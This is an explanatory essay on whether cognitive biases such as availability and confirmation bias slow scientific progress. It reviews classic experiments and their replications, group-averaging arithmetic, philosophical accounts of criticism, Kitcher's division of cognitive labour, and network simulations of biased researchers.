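# Do cognitive biases slow scientific progress as a whole?

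## What the question asks and what would answer it

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that tends in one direction instead of scattering at random. Psychologists have documented many of these errors since the 1960s, mostly by asking people short questions that they answer alone. Scientists, by contrast, publish, criticise and repeat one another's work, often for years, before others build on a result. Science as a whole could therefore lose little from the biases of individual scientists. But if nearly all scientists make the same mistake, the losses could be large and hard to see. The answer matters for how societies organise research, and for the forecast that a machine without human biases would quickly outpace human institutions.

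Many of the best-known biases arise from heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give quick judgements from little information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made the idea famous, looked back on their 1974 paper on heuristics in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983). They called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", but added that these shortcuts also produce predictable biases.

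Two patterns of judgement are most directly relevant to research. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or remember evidence that fits one's existing beliefs more than evidence that does not.

### Letters, famous names and number rules

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) started from an old law of memory that repetition strengthens associations. Common things therefore tend to come to mind easily, and people infer the reverse, that things that come to mind easily are common. This inference is usually reliable, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

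In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. All five appear more often as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters and 47 chose the third. The median estimate was that the letters appear twice as often in the first position as in the third. The proposed explanation was that people can search memory far more easily for words beginning with K than for words with K as the third letter. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for correct answers had no effect.

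A second experiment used recorded lists of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Listeners asked to write down the names they remembered recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Of the 99 other listeners asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. This is better evidence than the letter task because Tversky and Kahneman measured ease of recall instead of assuming it.

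They gave the same explanation for a finding that bears more directly on science. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman had shown untrained people clinical test material, such as patients' drawings, together with diagnoses. These judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes, apparently because suspicion calls eyes to mind. They kept this belief even when the material contained the opposite correlation. They also "discovered" much of the unvalidated lore that clinicians already held about these tests. This is a shared error, one that most members of a group make in the same direction, so averaging or mutual criticism does not remove it.

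*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment on confirmation. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who guesses "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that the set fits. Every other set that follows the guess will also fit, so only a set that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is wrong. Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more wrong rules, and one announced nothing. The six had tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, compared with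 fewer than four for students whose first rule was wrong. They had also tried many more sets that contradicted their own earlier reasoning. In 18 of the 22 cases where the first announcement was wrong, the student's reason for choosing the first set became at least part of the announced rule.

Wason considered other explanations. Students might have announced a rule just to end the session, though they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. Or they might have assumed, as in school number puzzles, that only one rule could fit. The second explanation is somewhat plausible for the thirteen, because ten of them got the rule right on their next attempt, after a single "no" from the experimenter, but it is less plausible for the nine who went on announcing wrong rules. The task measures only one part of confirmation bias, how people search for evidence, and not how they weigh or remember evidence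 they already have.

### What the experiments do and do not establish

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has been the most persistent critic of this research. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), a reply to Kahneman and Tversky, he objected that they measured people against needlessly narrow standards of good reasoning and explained the results by heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that were too vague to test. He and his colleagues hold that many heuristics suit the environments in which people use them, and that experimenters find errors by choosing questions on which a good heuristic happens to fail.

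Tversky and Kahneman's letter task was easy to criticize because all five of its letters appear more often in third place than in first. Of the 20 consonants in English, 12 appear more often in first place, so anyone who relied on that general pattern would get all five wrong. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, retested the task in German with a wider range of letters, including vowels, and asked about the first and second positions. They also measured availability by having other students produce words against the clock. For every letter tested, the students produced words with the letter in first place at least as readily as words with it in second place, so the availability heuristic predicts that people will never judge a letter to be more common in second place.

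That prediction failed. Across three studies with 581 students, judgements broadly followed the true order of the letters, but people pulled their estimates towards an even split. The size of the pull came from earlier research:

estimate = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50%)

If estimates are pulled towards the middle, a letter that stands first in 20 per cent of cases should get an estimate of about 41 per cent. This explanation fitted the answers better than either version of availability that the three psychologists tested, but it does not fully account for the original result. Such a pull cannot move an estimate past the middle, and the American participants in 1973 had put the share at two thirds. Sedlmeier and his co-authors suggested that those participants may have failed to ignore one- and two-letter words.

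A much larger retest in English, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), came out in between. It repeated ten known effects in 20 university participant pools and an online sample. On the original question, 52 per cent of people (1,612 of 3,088) favoured the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69 per cent in Tversky and Kahneman's study. The numerical estimates still clearly favoured the first position, and FORRT's *Availability*, part of an open-science group's replication atlas, lists the retest as successful on that measure. The letter bias therefore seems real in English but much weaker than textbooks suggest. These results don't bear on the famous-names task, although its lists were also designed so that the more famous group was the smaller one. Wason likewise chose a rule broader than the guesses his task invites. All three tasks show that a way of thinking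 can fail, but not how often it fails outside the laboratory.

Gigerenzer has since widened the charge in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), which accuses researchers of seeing biases where there is only random error or no demonstrable error at all. He defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between average judgement and a true value or norm. He adds that some errors can be corrected quickly by presenting the problem better. Only 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out from conditional probabilities how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have cancer. After they had learned to restate the problem as counts of women, 87 per cent could. He also cites a review by Hal Arkes and others that looked for evidence of harm in the studies that had demonstrated biases. It covered more than 1,000 studies of preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently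 depending on how the experimenter asks, and hundreds on the effects of wording. It found little or no evidence that the errors left people poorer, less healthy or less happy. Gigerenzer concedes that this lack of evidence is not evidence that the errors are harmless.

A third position is that the bias exists but is worth having. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, treat deciding as imagining possible outcomes, each of which takes time to imagine. If outcomes came to mind exactly as often as they occur, someone invited to play Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver would have to imagine 51 outcomes to be 99.99 per cent sure of thinking of death at least once. For a disaster with odds of one in a million, imagining nearly 700,000 outcomes would give only an even chance of considering it.

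They then derive the best way to spend a small number of imagined outcomes. Each outcome should come to mind in proportion to

probability × |value of the outcome − average value expected|

so that extreme outcomes are over-represented. With this rule one imagined outcome is nearly always enough to refuse the revolver. The estimates that result are biased, but they vary so much less from one occasion to the next that decisions improve. In a survey that Lieder and colleagues ran, people did overestimate the frequency of events more, the more extreme they judged them (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). The argument covers choices with something at stake, which the position of the letter K does not have. It also describes a single mind with seconds to spare. A research community has many minds and years, so a shortcut that is sensible for each member could still be a poor policy for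 all of them.

### What science adds to individual judgement

Wason remarked that in real life no authority tells people whether their inferences are correct. Science has built partial substitutes. In peer review, a journal or funder sends a manuscript or proposal to other experts before deciding on it, to catch flaws of method and reasoning that authors miss, or would rather ignore, in their own work. Replication means repeating a study with fresh data, which should expose results that came from chance, a local accident or one team's choices in the analysis. Specialisation guards against errors of ignorance, because a researcher who knows a narrow field in depth recognises claims that contradict known facts. It also helps with the division of cognitive labour, in which researchers pursue competing theories, methods and problems, so that one person's blind spot need not be everyone's. Another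 device, which Kahneman favoured, is "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Gigerenzer, quoted in *Danny Kahneman remembered by Gerd Gigerenzer* (2026), thought it perhaps Kahneman's most important legacy.

Each of these devices acts on work that someone has already done or proposed. This matters because bias could slow science in three ways.

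Scientists may accept false results. A researcher who looks only for confirming cases, as most of Wason's students did, publishes a claim that is wrong or too narrow, and others spend time building on it. Replication is meant to catch such errors, and when it does, it leaves a record that later observers can count.

Reviewers and readers who trust evidence more when it fits their beliefs may also resist true results, because they demand stronger evidence for a surprising finding than for a familiar one. Some of this caution is justified, since most surprising claims deserve suspicion. The harm is the delay beyond what an unbiased reading of the evidence would have required. Peer review can shorten that delay, but it can also lengthen it, because reviewers may share the belief that the finding challenges.

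The remaining possibility is that nobody tries a promising direction at all. This depends on the cognitive availability of a hypothesis, meaning how likely active researchers are to think of it given what they have worked on and whom they know. Such losses are the hardest to measure because, until someone has the idea, there is no manuscript to review and no result to repeat.

### The standard of proof

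Finding out whether a bias slows science requires comparing a research community with the same community without the bias, keeping the people, budgets, instruments and published record the same. Evidence that scientists are biased, or that science is slow, is not enough. The bias slows science if the unbiased community would reach the same knowledge with less work. The wasted share is the fraction of the actual research effort that the unbiased community would not have needed. For example, if finding the cause of a disease took a field 100 researcher-years and would have taken 80 without the bias, the wasted share is one fifth.

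The comparison must also specify what people would do instead of using the shortcut. On Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's account, someone who lost the availability heuristic without gaining extra time to think would make worse decisions than before. The wasted share could in principle be negative if an individual error happens to help the group. Gigerenzer similarly argues that in economics, departures from textbook rationality can leave people collectively better or worse off.

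Three other causes produce behaviour that looks like bias. Career incentives are the most important. A scientist who avoids a risky problem because their next job depends on publishing steadily may judge the problem's promise correctly, and an unbiased scientist with the same incentives would make the same choice. Gigerenzer complains that commentators routinely blame cognitive biases for such problems. His example is a Deutsche Bank report that traced the financial crisis to 17 cognitive biases instead of to reckless practices and a fragile financial system. Experimenters can roughly separate bias from incentives by paying participants for accuracy. The letter bias persisted when participants were paid, so lack of motive does not explain it. Outside the laboratory, the equivalent evidence is an error that persists where a researcher would gain by being right.

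A field may leave a good question unstudied because the instrument that could answer it is too expensive, and removing a bias would not make the instrument cheaper.

Missing information is harder to separate from bias, as a long-running argument about causes of death shows. In a 1978 study summarised in Read the Sequences' *Availability*, people judged homicide a more common cause of death than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. Murders may come to mind too easily, or people may reason soundly from what they hear but hear far more about murders. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks* states the second view in its subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". Scientists face the same difficulty with journals that rarely print failed experiments. Even a perfectly rational reader of such journals would overrate the published effects, and the remedy would be a fuller record of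 results.

Nobody can assemble and observe a scientific community without cognitive biases, so all the available evidence falls short of the ideal comparison in some way. Simulations can remove a bias while holding everything else fixed, but their communities are invented. Experiments on working scientists involve real expertise but usually measure only individual judgements. The historical record covers real communities and real delays, but any effects of bias are mixed with those of incentives, cost and ignorance.

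## Theory: which errors cancel in a group and which do not

The simplest way for a group to improve on its members is to average their judgements. Suppose N people estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a drug. Each estimate is the true value plus an error b that everyone shares and a personal error that is zero on average. The personal errors have standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they scatter. The correlation between any two people's personal errors is ρ, which is 0 if people err independently and 1 if their errors always match.

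The average of the N estimates misses the truth by b plus the average personal error. Because personal errors have a mean of zero, the expected square of that miss is b² plus the variance of the average personal error. To find this variance, add σ² for each of the N people and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by N². The result is σ²/N + ρσ²(N − 1)/N, which gives

expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

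In *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, Gruber and Buettner (2023) credit Ueda and Nakano (1996) with a more general version, in which the true value also varies.

With b = 3 and σ = 10, groups of different sizes would do as follows.

| Number of people | Expected squared error if ρ = 0 | Expected squared error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 |
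| 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 10 | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 9.01 | 29 |

A hundred independent people reduce the error from 109 to 10, and 9 of the remaining 10 is shared error. Adding another 9,900 people would reduce it by less than 1. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred people reduce the error only to 30, and adding more people cannot bring it below 29. These hundred people reduce personal error less than five independent people would.

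The errors that remain in a large group are therefore b² and ρσ², which have different sources. An instrument that always reads high gives everyone who uses it the same b. A shared dataset raises ρ if it makes everyone's estimates too high on some questions and too low on others. The two errors look alike on any single question, because nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction.

In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue, without measuring ρ, that scientists cannot avoid some of this dependence because they need common methods and training to understand and trust one another's results. But close colleagues who repeat one another's work also repeat its assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Duede and Evans add that open data can make this worse if the best early dataset becomes the standard and crowds out equally promising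 alternatives.

Experiments on crowds show that averaging does not remove every error. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) describes three experiments in which people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average answers were off by 16.5, 1.8 and 28.4 per cent respectively. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that for the paper strip, where the average was accurate, larger groups were steadily more likely to come within 5 per cent of the truth. It attributes the fame of crowd wisdom to the attention that successes attract, which would be an example of the availability heuristic.

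*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared crowds with single members drawn from them, allowing for both bias and correlation, and found that the crowd almost always had the smaller expected squared error. It also found that the most useful person to add is one whose errors run opposite to everyone else's, sometimes even when someone more skilled is available. But whether bias slows science depends on how the community compares with the same community without the bias, not with one of its members. By that standard, all of b² is a loss.

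### The case that bias is expensive

Scientists usually change their minds as evidence comes in rather than by averaging their opinions, and a bias can make them need more evidence to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in *Faster Than Science* (2008) that academic science processes evidence very inefficiently because each time scientists shift their beliefs without justification, someone has to supply an extra justified argument to shift them back.

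Bayes' rule gives the number of extra experiments needed to overcome such a shift. The odds on a hypothesis after an experiment are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose every experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. Starting from even odds, seven experiments bring the odds to 128 to 1, or more than 99 per cent. If a groundless prejudice first moves the odds to 8 to 1 against, reaching the same confidence takes ten experiments, so three of the ten, or 30 per cent, are wasted.

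A bias that acts on each new result slows progress more. Someone who starts at even odds but gives every result only half its proper weight, treating odds of 2 to 1 as about 1.4 to 1, needs 14 experiments instead of seven to reach the same confidence. The number of extra experiments grows with the amount of evidence needed to answer the question.

These errors slow a community only if its members err in the same direction. Yudkowsky describes the unjustified shifts as noise, but independent noise cancels out in a large group. If some scientists are too harsh on a hypothesis and others too kind, the community may need little extra evidence. His argument is stronger for herd behaviour, as with physicists who accept an idea only once enough colleagues have. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all possible outcomes of a measurement occur. He thought it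 had gained support while the justification for it stayed essentially the same. A commenter objected that later work on decoherence, a process that makes the other outcomes unobservable, had given physicists a new reason to take the interpretation seriously. Yudkowsky also complains about powerful senior academics who demand ever more evidence, but some may be protecting their careers, which is a matter of incentives rather than cognitive bias.

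His other argument is that finding a hypothesis worth testing takes more evidence than confirming it. He imagines that the right answer is one of the roughly 4 billion equations that 32 binary digits can specify. If all are equally likely at the start, evidence must multiply the odds on the right one by nearly 480 million to make it 10 per cent likely. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes a further factor of only 81. Measured in doublings of the odds, the first step takes about 29 and the second about six, so more than four fifths of the evidence is needed before anyone has a hypothesis worth testing.

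The scientific method has rules for testing hypotheses but hardly any for finding them. Yudkowsky writes that if a robot-operated Ouija board kept producing hypotheses that passed their tests, no rule in the official method would forbid using it. In practice scientists search by judgement, where heuristics have the most influence. He limits the argument to non-routine science, because a researcher choosing between two or three obvious alternatives has little searching to do.

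One reader replied that the community does weigh plausibility, even if no individual does it well. Colleagues and funders together decide which ideas deserve attention, and nobody would fund the Ouija board. The reader thought that this collective judgement amounts to the Bayesian analysis that Yudkowsky found missing. The reader argued that physicists accepted general relativity after a rather inaccurate measurement of starlight bending around the sun because they already found the theory convincing, and that they ignored repeated reports of cold fusion because they found it implausible. On this view, science is slow because the calculation is too large for one person and has to be spread over many.

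This is a good answer for ideas that someone has already put forward, but it doesn't cover how ideas get that far. If funders and colleagues share a bias, they will filter ideas with that same bias.

Another comment weakens the search argument more directly. Earlier observations, existing theories and available instruments rule out most of the 4 billion equations before a researcher starts, so the equations are not all equally likely. The scientific community has therefore done much of the search publicly, over generations. How much remains for individual insight probably varies widely between problems, and Yudkowsky's arithmetic cannot determine it.

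### Criticism among biased people

Philosophers who trust science more than Yudkowsky does often think no better of individual scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* traces this tradition to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper, who all made critical exchange central to establishing knowledge. Popper granted in 1945 that everyone, including scientists, suffers from a system of prejudices (quoted in Kaebnick 2021, *Boston Review*).

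Popper instead attributed objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". The longer extract in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) gives two conditions for it. Scientists must be free to criticise, so that rivals respond to a colleague's total conviction by looking for flaws. They must also settle disputes by observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. A scientist can then be thoroughly biased without doing much harm, if the critics have different biases.

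The philosopher Helen Longino has worked out more fully what the critics must be like. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she argues that data never support a hypothesis on their own. Scientists need background assumptions to connect the two, for example when they take a correlation as evidence of a cause, and people with different assumptions can read the same data differently. She sets four conditions for criticism that can correct such assumptions:

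- The community has recognised public forums for criticism.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- Its members accept some public standards to which critics can appeal.
- Intellectual authority is equal enough that no one can exclude a relevant point of view by power.

Longino claims that a community of this kind weeds out individuals' idiosyncratic preferences, but not that it can do without background assumptions. In the formula, ordinary criticism reduces personal errors, while b consists of the assumptions that all the critics share. Her condition of equal authority could also reduce b, by bringing in people who do not hold those assumptions. Real fields meet her conditions only in part, so criticism usually achieves less than her theory describes.

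Experiments suggest that argument can do much better than averaging. In the selection task, another of Wason's puzzles, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, report that about 10 per cent of people solve the task alone, compared with 80 per cent in groups.

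Argument can sometimes remove an error that most members of a group make, whereas a majority vote would have kept it. Argument also did more than spread the answer from people who already had it. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, a random group of five contains a solver only 41 per cent of the time, and Mercier and Sperber describe groups that reached the right answer although no member had it at first. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them, not out of deference to a clever colleague.

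Mercier and Sperber explain these results by proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments. If so, confirmation bias is useful to a group, because each member can gather the best case for one answer and leave the others to attack it. This takes less effort than if every member examined every answer impartially. Later versions of Wason's number task fit this account. Fewer than one in ten people refute their own guess, even when told to try. When the guess appears to come from someone else, more people try to refute it, and they give it up more readily.

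Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that whatever reasoning evolved for, people now also use it for private reflection and decisions. The limits on the group results matter more here than this dispute about origins. In the selection task, one member can demonstrate the answer to the others in minutes, whereas scientists at the edge of knowledge may have to wait years for a decisive experiment. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that studies of groups on other kinds of task have had very mixed results. They also point out that the benefit depends on disagreement. When people who already agree discuss a question, each adds arguments for the common view, nobody tests those arguments, and the group becomes more confident.

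### How individual errors can spread effort usefully

Even scientists who judged every approach correctly could hold back their community if they all chose the same one. Suppose that approach A to a problem has a 0.6 chance of success and approach B has a 0.3 chance. If everyone works on A, the community succeeds with probability 0.6. If half of them work on B instead, the community fails only when both approaches fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of success rises to 0.72.

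This example assumes that half the staff is enough to give each approach its full chance of success. If halving the staff reduced both chances by more than about a fifth, the community would do better to keep everyone on A. The example also assumes that the two outcomes are independent. If B could work only when A did, splitting the staff would add nothing.

The standard form of the problem comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which describes chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photography is more likely to reveal it than model-building is. Being rational, they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

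Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the two chances simply add up. In one version of his model, n workers give a method a success probability of p(1 − e^(−kn)). This rises quickly with the early recruits and levels off at p, and k measures how quickly. If the better method has a ceiling of p₁, the other p₂, and there are N workers in all, the community should divide whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

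Dividing the community between methods therefore helps when the community is large, when extra workers quickly raise a method's chance of success, or when the methods are about equally promising. With 100 chemists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.1, the best division is about 53 to 47, which gives a 0.89 chance of success, compared with 0.60 if all choose the better method.

Selfish chemists can come close to this division without anyone directing them. Kitcher supposes that they compete for a prize, which everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. As more chemists use the better method, each one's chance of winning with it falls, until some do better by switching. In the same example, about two thirds end up on the better method, and the community's chance of success is again about 0.89. But if a method yields almost nothing until many people work on it, a chemist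 gains nothing by switching to it alone, so a large community can stay on the other method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors might solve this problem, because they can move whole teams.

He adds that stubbornness or national loyalty may sometimes serve the same purpose as ambition. Removing a bias could then slow science. A scientist who overrates approach B is making a mistake, but if enough people made it, the community's chance of success would rise from 0.6 to 0.72. The availability heuristic could just as easily have the opposite effect, by drawing people from B to an approach that everyone is already talking about. Biases also help in this way only if scientists don't coordinate, because unbiased scientists who cared about their field's success, or funders who directed them, could deliberately choose the better split.

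Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, looked for such effects in real disputes. In *It Isn’t The Thought That Counts* (2001), she uses the neutral term "decision vectors" for influences such as pride, peer pressure and confirmation bias, because they can help or harm a community depending on how they are distributed. Her main example is continental drift, the theory that continents move. Before the 1960s, geologists who accepted the theory tended to have worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence was. One of them, Arthur Holmes, defended a version of the theory in a 1944 textbook. Young British researchers who later helped develop plate tectonics learned geology from that book. Solomon observes that they therefore began with a confirmation bias towards drift.

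In *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning* (1992), Solomon had already argued that the availability heuristic played a role in the debate over continental drift. When new evidence for drift appeared in the 1960s, geologists were most impressed by data they had produced themselves or seen in striking pictures at a conference, and the specialities closest to the data accepted the theory first. Every speciality eventually accepted it, so people who overrated different pieces of evidence still reached the same conclusion.

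The example is less clear than she suggests, because some of the useful disagreement may have come from knowledge instead of bias. A geologist who has examined rocks in South Africa has better information than one who has not.

Solomon's account of genetics shows the opposite outcome. She argues that support for the view that genes in the nucleus control the cell was so one-sided that biologists were slow to accept important work by Barbara McClintock and Ruth Sager, and lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's work on inheritance outside the nucleus. She concludes that "there is no invisible hand of reason." *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of the models that followed Kitcher's, also traces many of the benefits of dividing cognitive labor to differences among researchers. Simulated research networks can test how much of that benefit remains when researchers share the same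 biases.

### Ideas that nobody proposes

Critics can only attack a claim that someone has made, and Kitcher's chemists already know that both methods exist, so neither mechanism helps with a hypothesis that no one has thought of.

A large community has some protection against overlooking a hypothesis, because only one person needs to think of it. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If shared training has instead sorted them into ten schools whose members all think alike, each school in effect has only one such chance. The probability then falls to about 1 per cent, even though each researcher's own chance is still one in 1,000.

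Longino's call for more points of view comes closest to a remedy for missed hypotheses, since newcomers with different assumptions may also think of different ones. Better reviewing and more replication would do little to help, so Yudkowsky's argument about the search for hypotheses is harder to answer than his argument about prejudice. He shows that the loss could be large, but not that it often is.

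Together, these theories predict that bias slows science little where rival groups hold different views and can test each other's claims, more where a whole field shares an assumption, and most where a good hypothesis is unlikely to occur to anyone in the field. If so, fields with an active opposition should correct their errors sooner than fields without one. Reforms of peer review and replication should reduce false results without much changing what researchers study, and publication records should show promising topics that researchers neglected although they had the money and instruments to pursue them. Frequent independent discoveries of the same idea would count against the prediction, because they would suggest that most good ideas are likely to occur to several people.

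## Simulations of research communities with biased members

Many simulations of biased research communities build on a model of learning among neighbours that two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, published in 1998. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, adapted it to researchers choosing between an old medical treatment and a new one. Each round has the same steps:

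1. Every researcher holds a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. Each tries whichever treatment they think better and counts the successes.
3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
4. Each revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

Every researcher already knows how well the old treatment works, so testing it again provides no information about the new one. If all the researchers go back to the old treatment, they stop learning about the new one and never return to it. Otherwise, the simulation ends when they are all more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better. Both treatments are available from the start, so the model can show researchers abandoning a good idea but not failing to think of one.

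Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The new treatment is better, but only the last two believe so, and only they test it. Each gets an unlucky result, with a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

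The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Their own result lowers the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, so on that result alone they would keep testing. Their colleague's result then lowers the odds to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and they stop. The other three are more doubtful still, so nobody tests the better treatment again, although none of them has reasoned badly. Two unlucky results occur together 16 per cent of the time.

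In these simulations, researchers' beliefs determine which evidence they collect, so a researcher who responds too little to discouraging results can help the community by continuing to collect evidence. In the previous section's calculations about prejudice, by contrast, evidence kept arriving whatever people believed, and a bias could only increase the amount they needed.

### Less communication and more stubbornness

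Zollman compared communities in which everyone sees everyone's results with circles in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, running each arrangement 10,000 times. The circles settled on the better treatment more often, but took much longer. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among networks of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted accuracy better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links tended to be more accurate.

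Sparse networks are more reliable because an unlucky result reaches fewer people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. Good results also reach fewer people in sparse networks, which is why these networks are slow.

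In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found the same benefit from stubbornness. Researchers who began with more extreme beliefs took longer to change their minds, and their communities were more often right. But when he combined extreme beliefs with sparse communication, the disagreement never ended and the community failed to settle on the truth. Communities benefited from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for them to test their options properly and then gives way to agreement. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue that many apparently unrelated aids to group problem-solving work this way, including reluctance to change, garbled communication and sparse networks.

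It is much less clear how often real research meets the conditions for this benefit. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had set the success rate at 0.5 for the old treatment and 0.501 for the new one, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the new treatment succeeds 501 times on average, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 either way. The new treatment therefore looks worse than the old one in about 46 per cent of batches.

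With ten researchers and a success rate of 0.51, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points. It disappeared at a success rate of 0.525, where only about 5 per cent of batches are misleading. The advantage also shrank as communities grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected communities were right 99.12 per cent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. Circles were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

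In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) reached a similar conclusion with a different type of model, in which researchers search a landscape of possible approaches. Mixing researchers with different learning heuristics helped only when the problem was hard enough.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which real fields resemble the hard cases, and that this should reduce confidence in the effect. They add that withholding data from colleagues is a strange remedy where data are scarce. Researchers could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or have some people keep exploring both options, while still sharing every result with everyone. They also point to a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants push their own view regardless of the evidence. In that model, well-connected communities did better than sparsely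 connected ones.

The extra accuracy matters less if mistakes can be corrected later. In the model, a wrong conclusion is permanent, but real fields sometimes reopen a question, as medicine did after decades of dismissing a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. The model therefore probably exaggerates the value of avoiding the last few errors.

Random starting beliefs matter at least as much, because they ensure that some researchers usually lean each way. If all of them start out favouring the old treatment, nobody tests the new one, and communication can't help because there are no results to share. With six researchers and random beliefs, this happens in 1.6 per cent of runs. Suppose the old treatment's successes come to mind so easily that each researcher has an 80 per cent chance of favouring it at the start. All six then favour it in 26 per cent of runs. Stubbornness is useful when researchers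 are stubborn about different things, which is no longer the case when they share an error.

### Adding confirmation bias

Zollman's stubborn researchers still took account of every result they saw. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) let simulated researchers ignore unwelcome results in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, a simplified version of a larger study they published in 2024. The researchers choose between two options, which succeed at rates of 0.5 and 0.499, and are uncertain about both. They tally each option's successes and failures, starting with a few imaginary trials, and test the option with the higher success rate so far.

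The bias affects what they do with a colleague's results. A researcher calculates λ, the probability of exactly that result given their current beliefs, and accepts the result with probability

λ^t

where t is the strength of the bias. If t is 0, everyone accepts everything. As t rises, results that a researcher did not expect become less and less likely to count. Researchers always accept their own results.

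Stronger bias made groups more accurate at every size tested, but slower to agree. Researchers who preferred the better option needed more contrary evidence before they gave it up, so the group kept testing both options for longer. Without the bias, every group reached agreement within 10,000 rounds. At the strongest setting (t = 0.75), it took about 30,000 rounds for more than 95 per cent of groups to do so.

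The formula can also make researchers ignore evidence that agrees with their beliefs, because any exact count out of 1,000 trials is improbable. For a researcher who is sure that an option succeeds half the time, even the most likely result, exactly 500 successes, has a probability of only 0.025. With t at 0.5, this researcher would ignore a report of 500 successes 84 per cent of the time and a report of 540 about 97 per cent of the time. A higher t therefore slants the evidence and also reduces communication, and reducing communication by itself helps on hard problems in Zollman's model. In the 2024 study, a cruder rule, under which researchers asked only whether a result favoured the option they preferred, gave the same pattern. This makes it less likely that lost communication explains the whole benefit, although the cruder rule also discards some results.

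The same study tested a stronger bias, in which researchers discarded every result they considered less probable than a fixed threshold. Groups often split permanently, because those who preferred the worse option discarded all the evidence against it as too improbable. As the threshold rose, agreement on either option became rarer, and at high thresholds fewer individuals held the correct belief. A small amount of this bias sometimes helped slightly, for the same reason as before.

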